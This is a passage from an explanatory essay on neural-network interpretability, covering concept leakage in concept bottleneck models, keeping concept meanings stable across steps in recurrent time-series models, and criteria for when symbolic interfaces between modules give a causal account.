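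This is a strong case for using such models, because many people would accept a partly explained prediction if the alternative is wrong more than half the time. The comparison of weights is less reassuring, because 500 small weights can matter more together than five large ones, and the additional 26 points of accuracy must come from outside the 22 concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model without leakage is no better explained, because an incomplete list of concepts can't fully account for its predictions either. This confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's answer. Twenty-two concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to a species, but if a model uses only those concepts, someone who knows their values and the model's rule can predict exactly what it will output, including its mistakes. Predicting the more accurate model's output exactly also requires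 knowing the 500 unnamed values.

### Meanings that have to last

In a recurrent network, a named value also has to keep its meaning from one step to the next. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for recurrent networks, state-space models and other sequence models. Its example is an engineer monitoring a machine's temperature. "Overheating" describes the machine now, while "thermal stress" builds up over time, so the network has to carry it forward and update it.

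De Felice and colleagues propose training such a network with three terms:

loss = α × task error + β × concept error + γ × propagation error

The concept error checks the values that the network reads from its input, and the propagation error checks those it predicts for later steps. Without the propagation error, the meaning of the predicted values can drift. If each stored value had a 1 per cent chance of losing its meaning at each step and never regained it, about 37 per cent would still be correct after 100 steps. The rules that update the values also need constraints, such as a requirement that thermal stress can't fall while the machine is overheating.

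If this worked, an engineer could correct the thermal stress once and the later forecasts would change accordingly. De Felice and colleagues support their proposal with arguments, not experiments, and they describe controlling leakage over time as an open problem, which could be harder than controlling it in a single pass. The small networks that Csordás and colleagues studied stored whole sequences by magnitude. A recurrent network could in principle do something similar, using the first digit of "thermal stress" for the stress and the later digits to store other information. Rounding the value at every step would remove those digits but also make slow changes harder to represent.

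### When symbols give a causal account

A symbolic constraint yields a causal account only if one module can affect another solely through the symbols. To test this, an analyst can find two inputs that produce the same symbols and check whether the receiver ever responds differently. A soft concept bottleneck fails this test if the analyst reads its values as yes or no, because 0.92 and 0.90 both count as yes but the receiver can respond differently to them. Concept-Based Memory Reasoning fails if the selector chooses different rules for the two inputs.

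The symbols also need stable meanings. In all three versions of Kottur and colleagues' game, the agents could communicate only through symbols, but the symbols kept the same meanings in both rounds only in the last version. New inputs are a good test of this, since a code that merely lists the training examples will fail on them.

Finally, changing a symbol has to change the answer in the way the program predicts. Barbiero describes a simple measure called the causal concept effect, which is the average output with a concept switched on minus the average with it switched off. If a car brakes 20 per cent of the time when an analyst sets "green light" to true and always brakes when it is set to false, the effect is −0.8. But an average can hide opposite effects in different situations, so predicting each answer before making the change is better. In the readable code, replacing 4 with 1 after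 X should turn "red square" into "blue square" and leave the shape unchanged.

These conditions apply only to the exchange between modules, so they can explain why "black wings" counts towards "raven", but not how the network recognised black wings. A designer could satisfy all of them by letting one module work out the entire answer and send it as a single word, but the resulting program, though correct, would have only one line.
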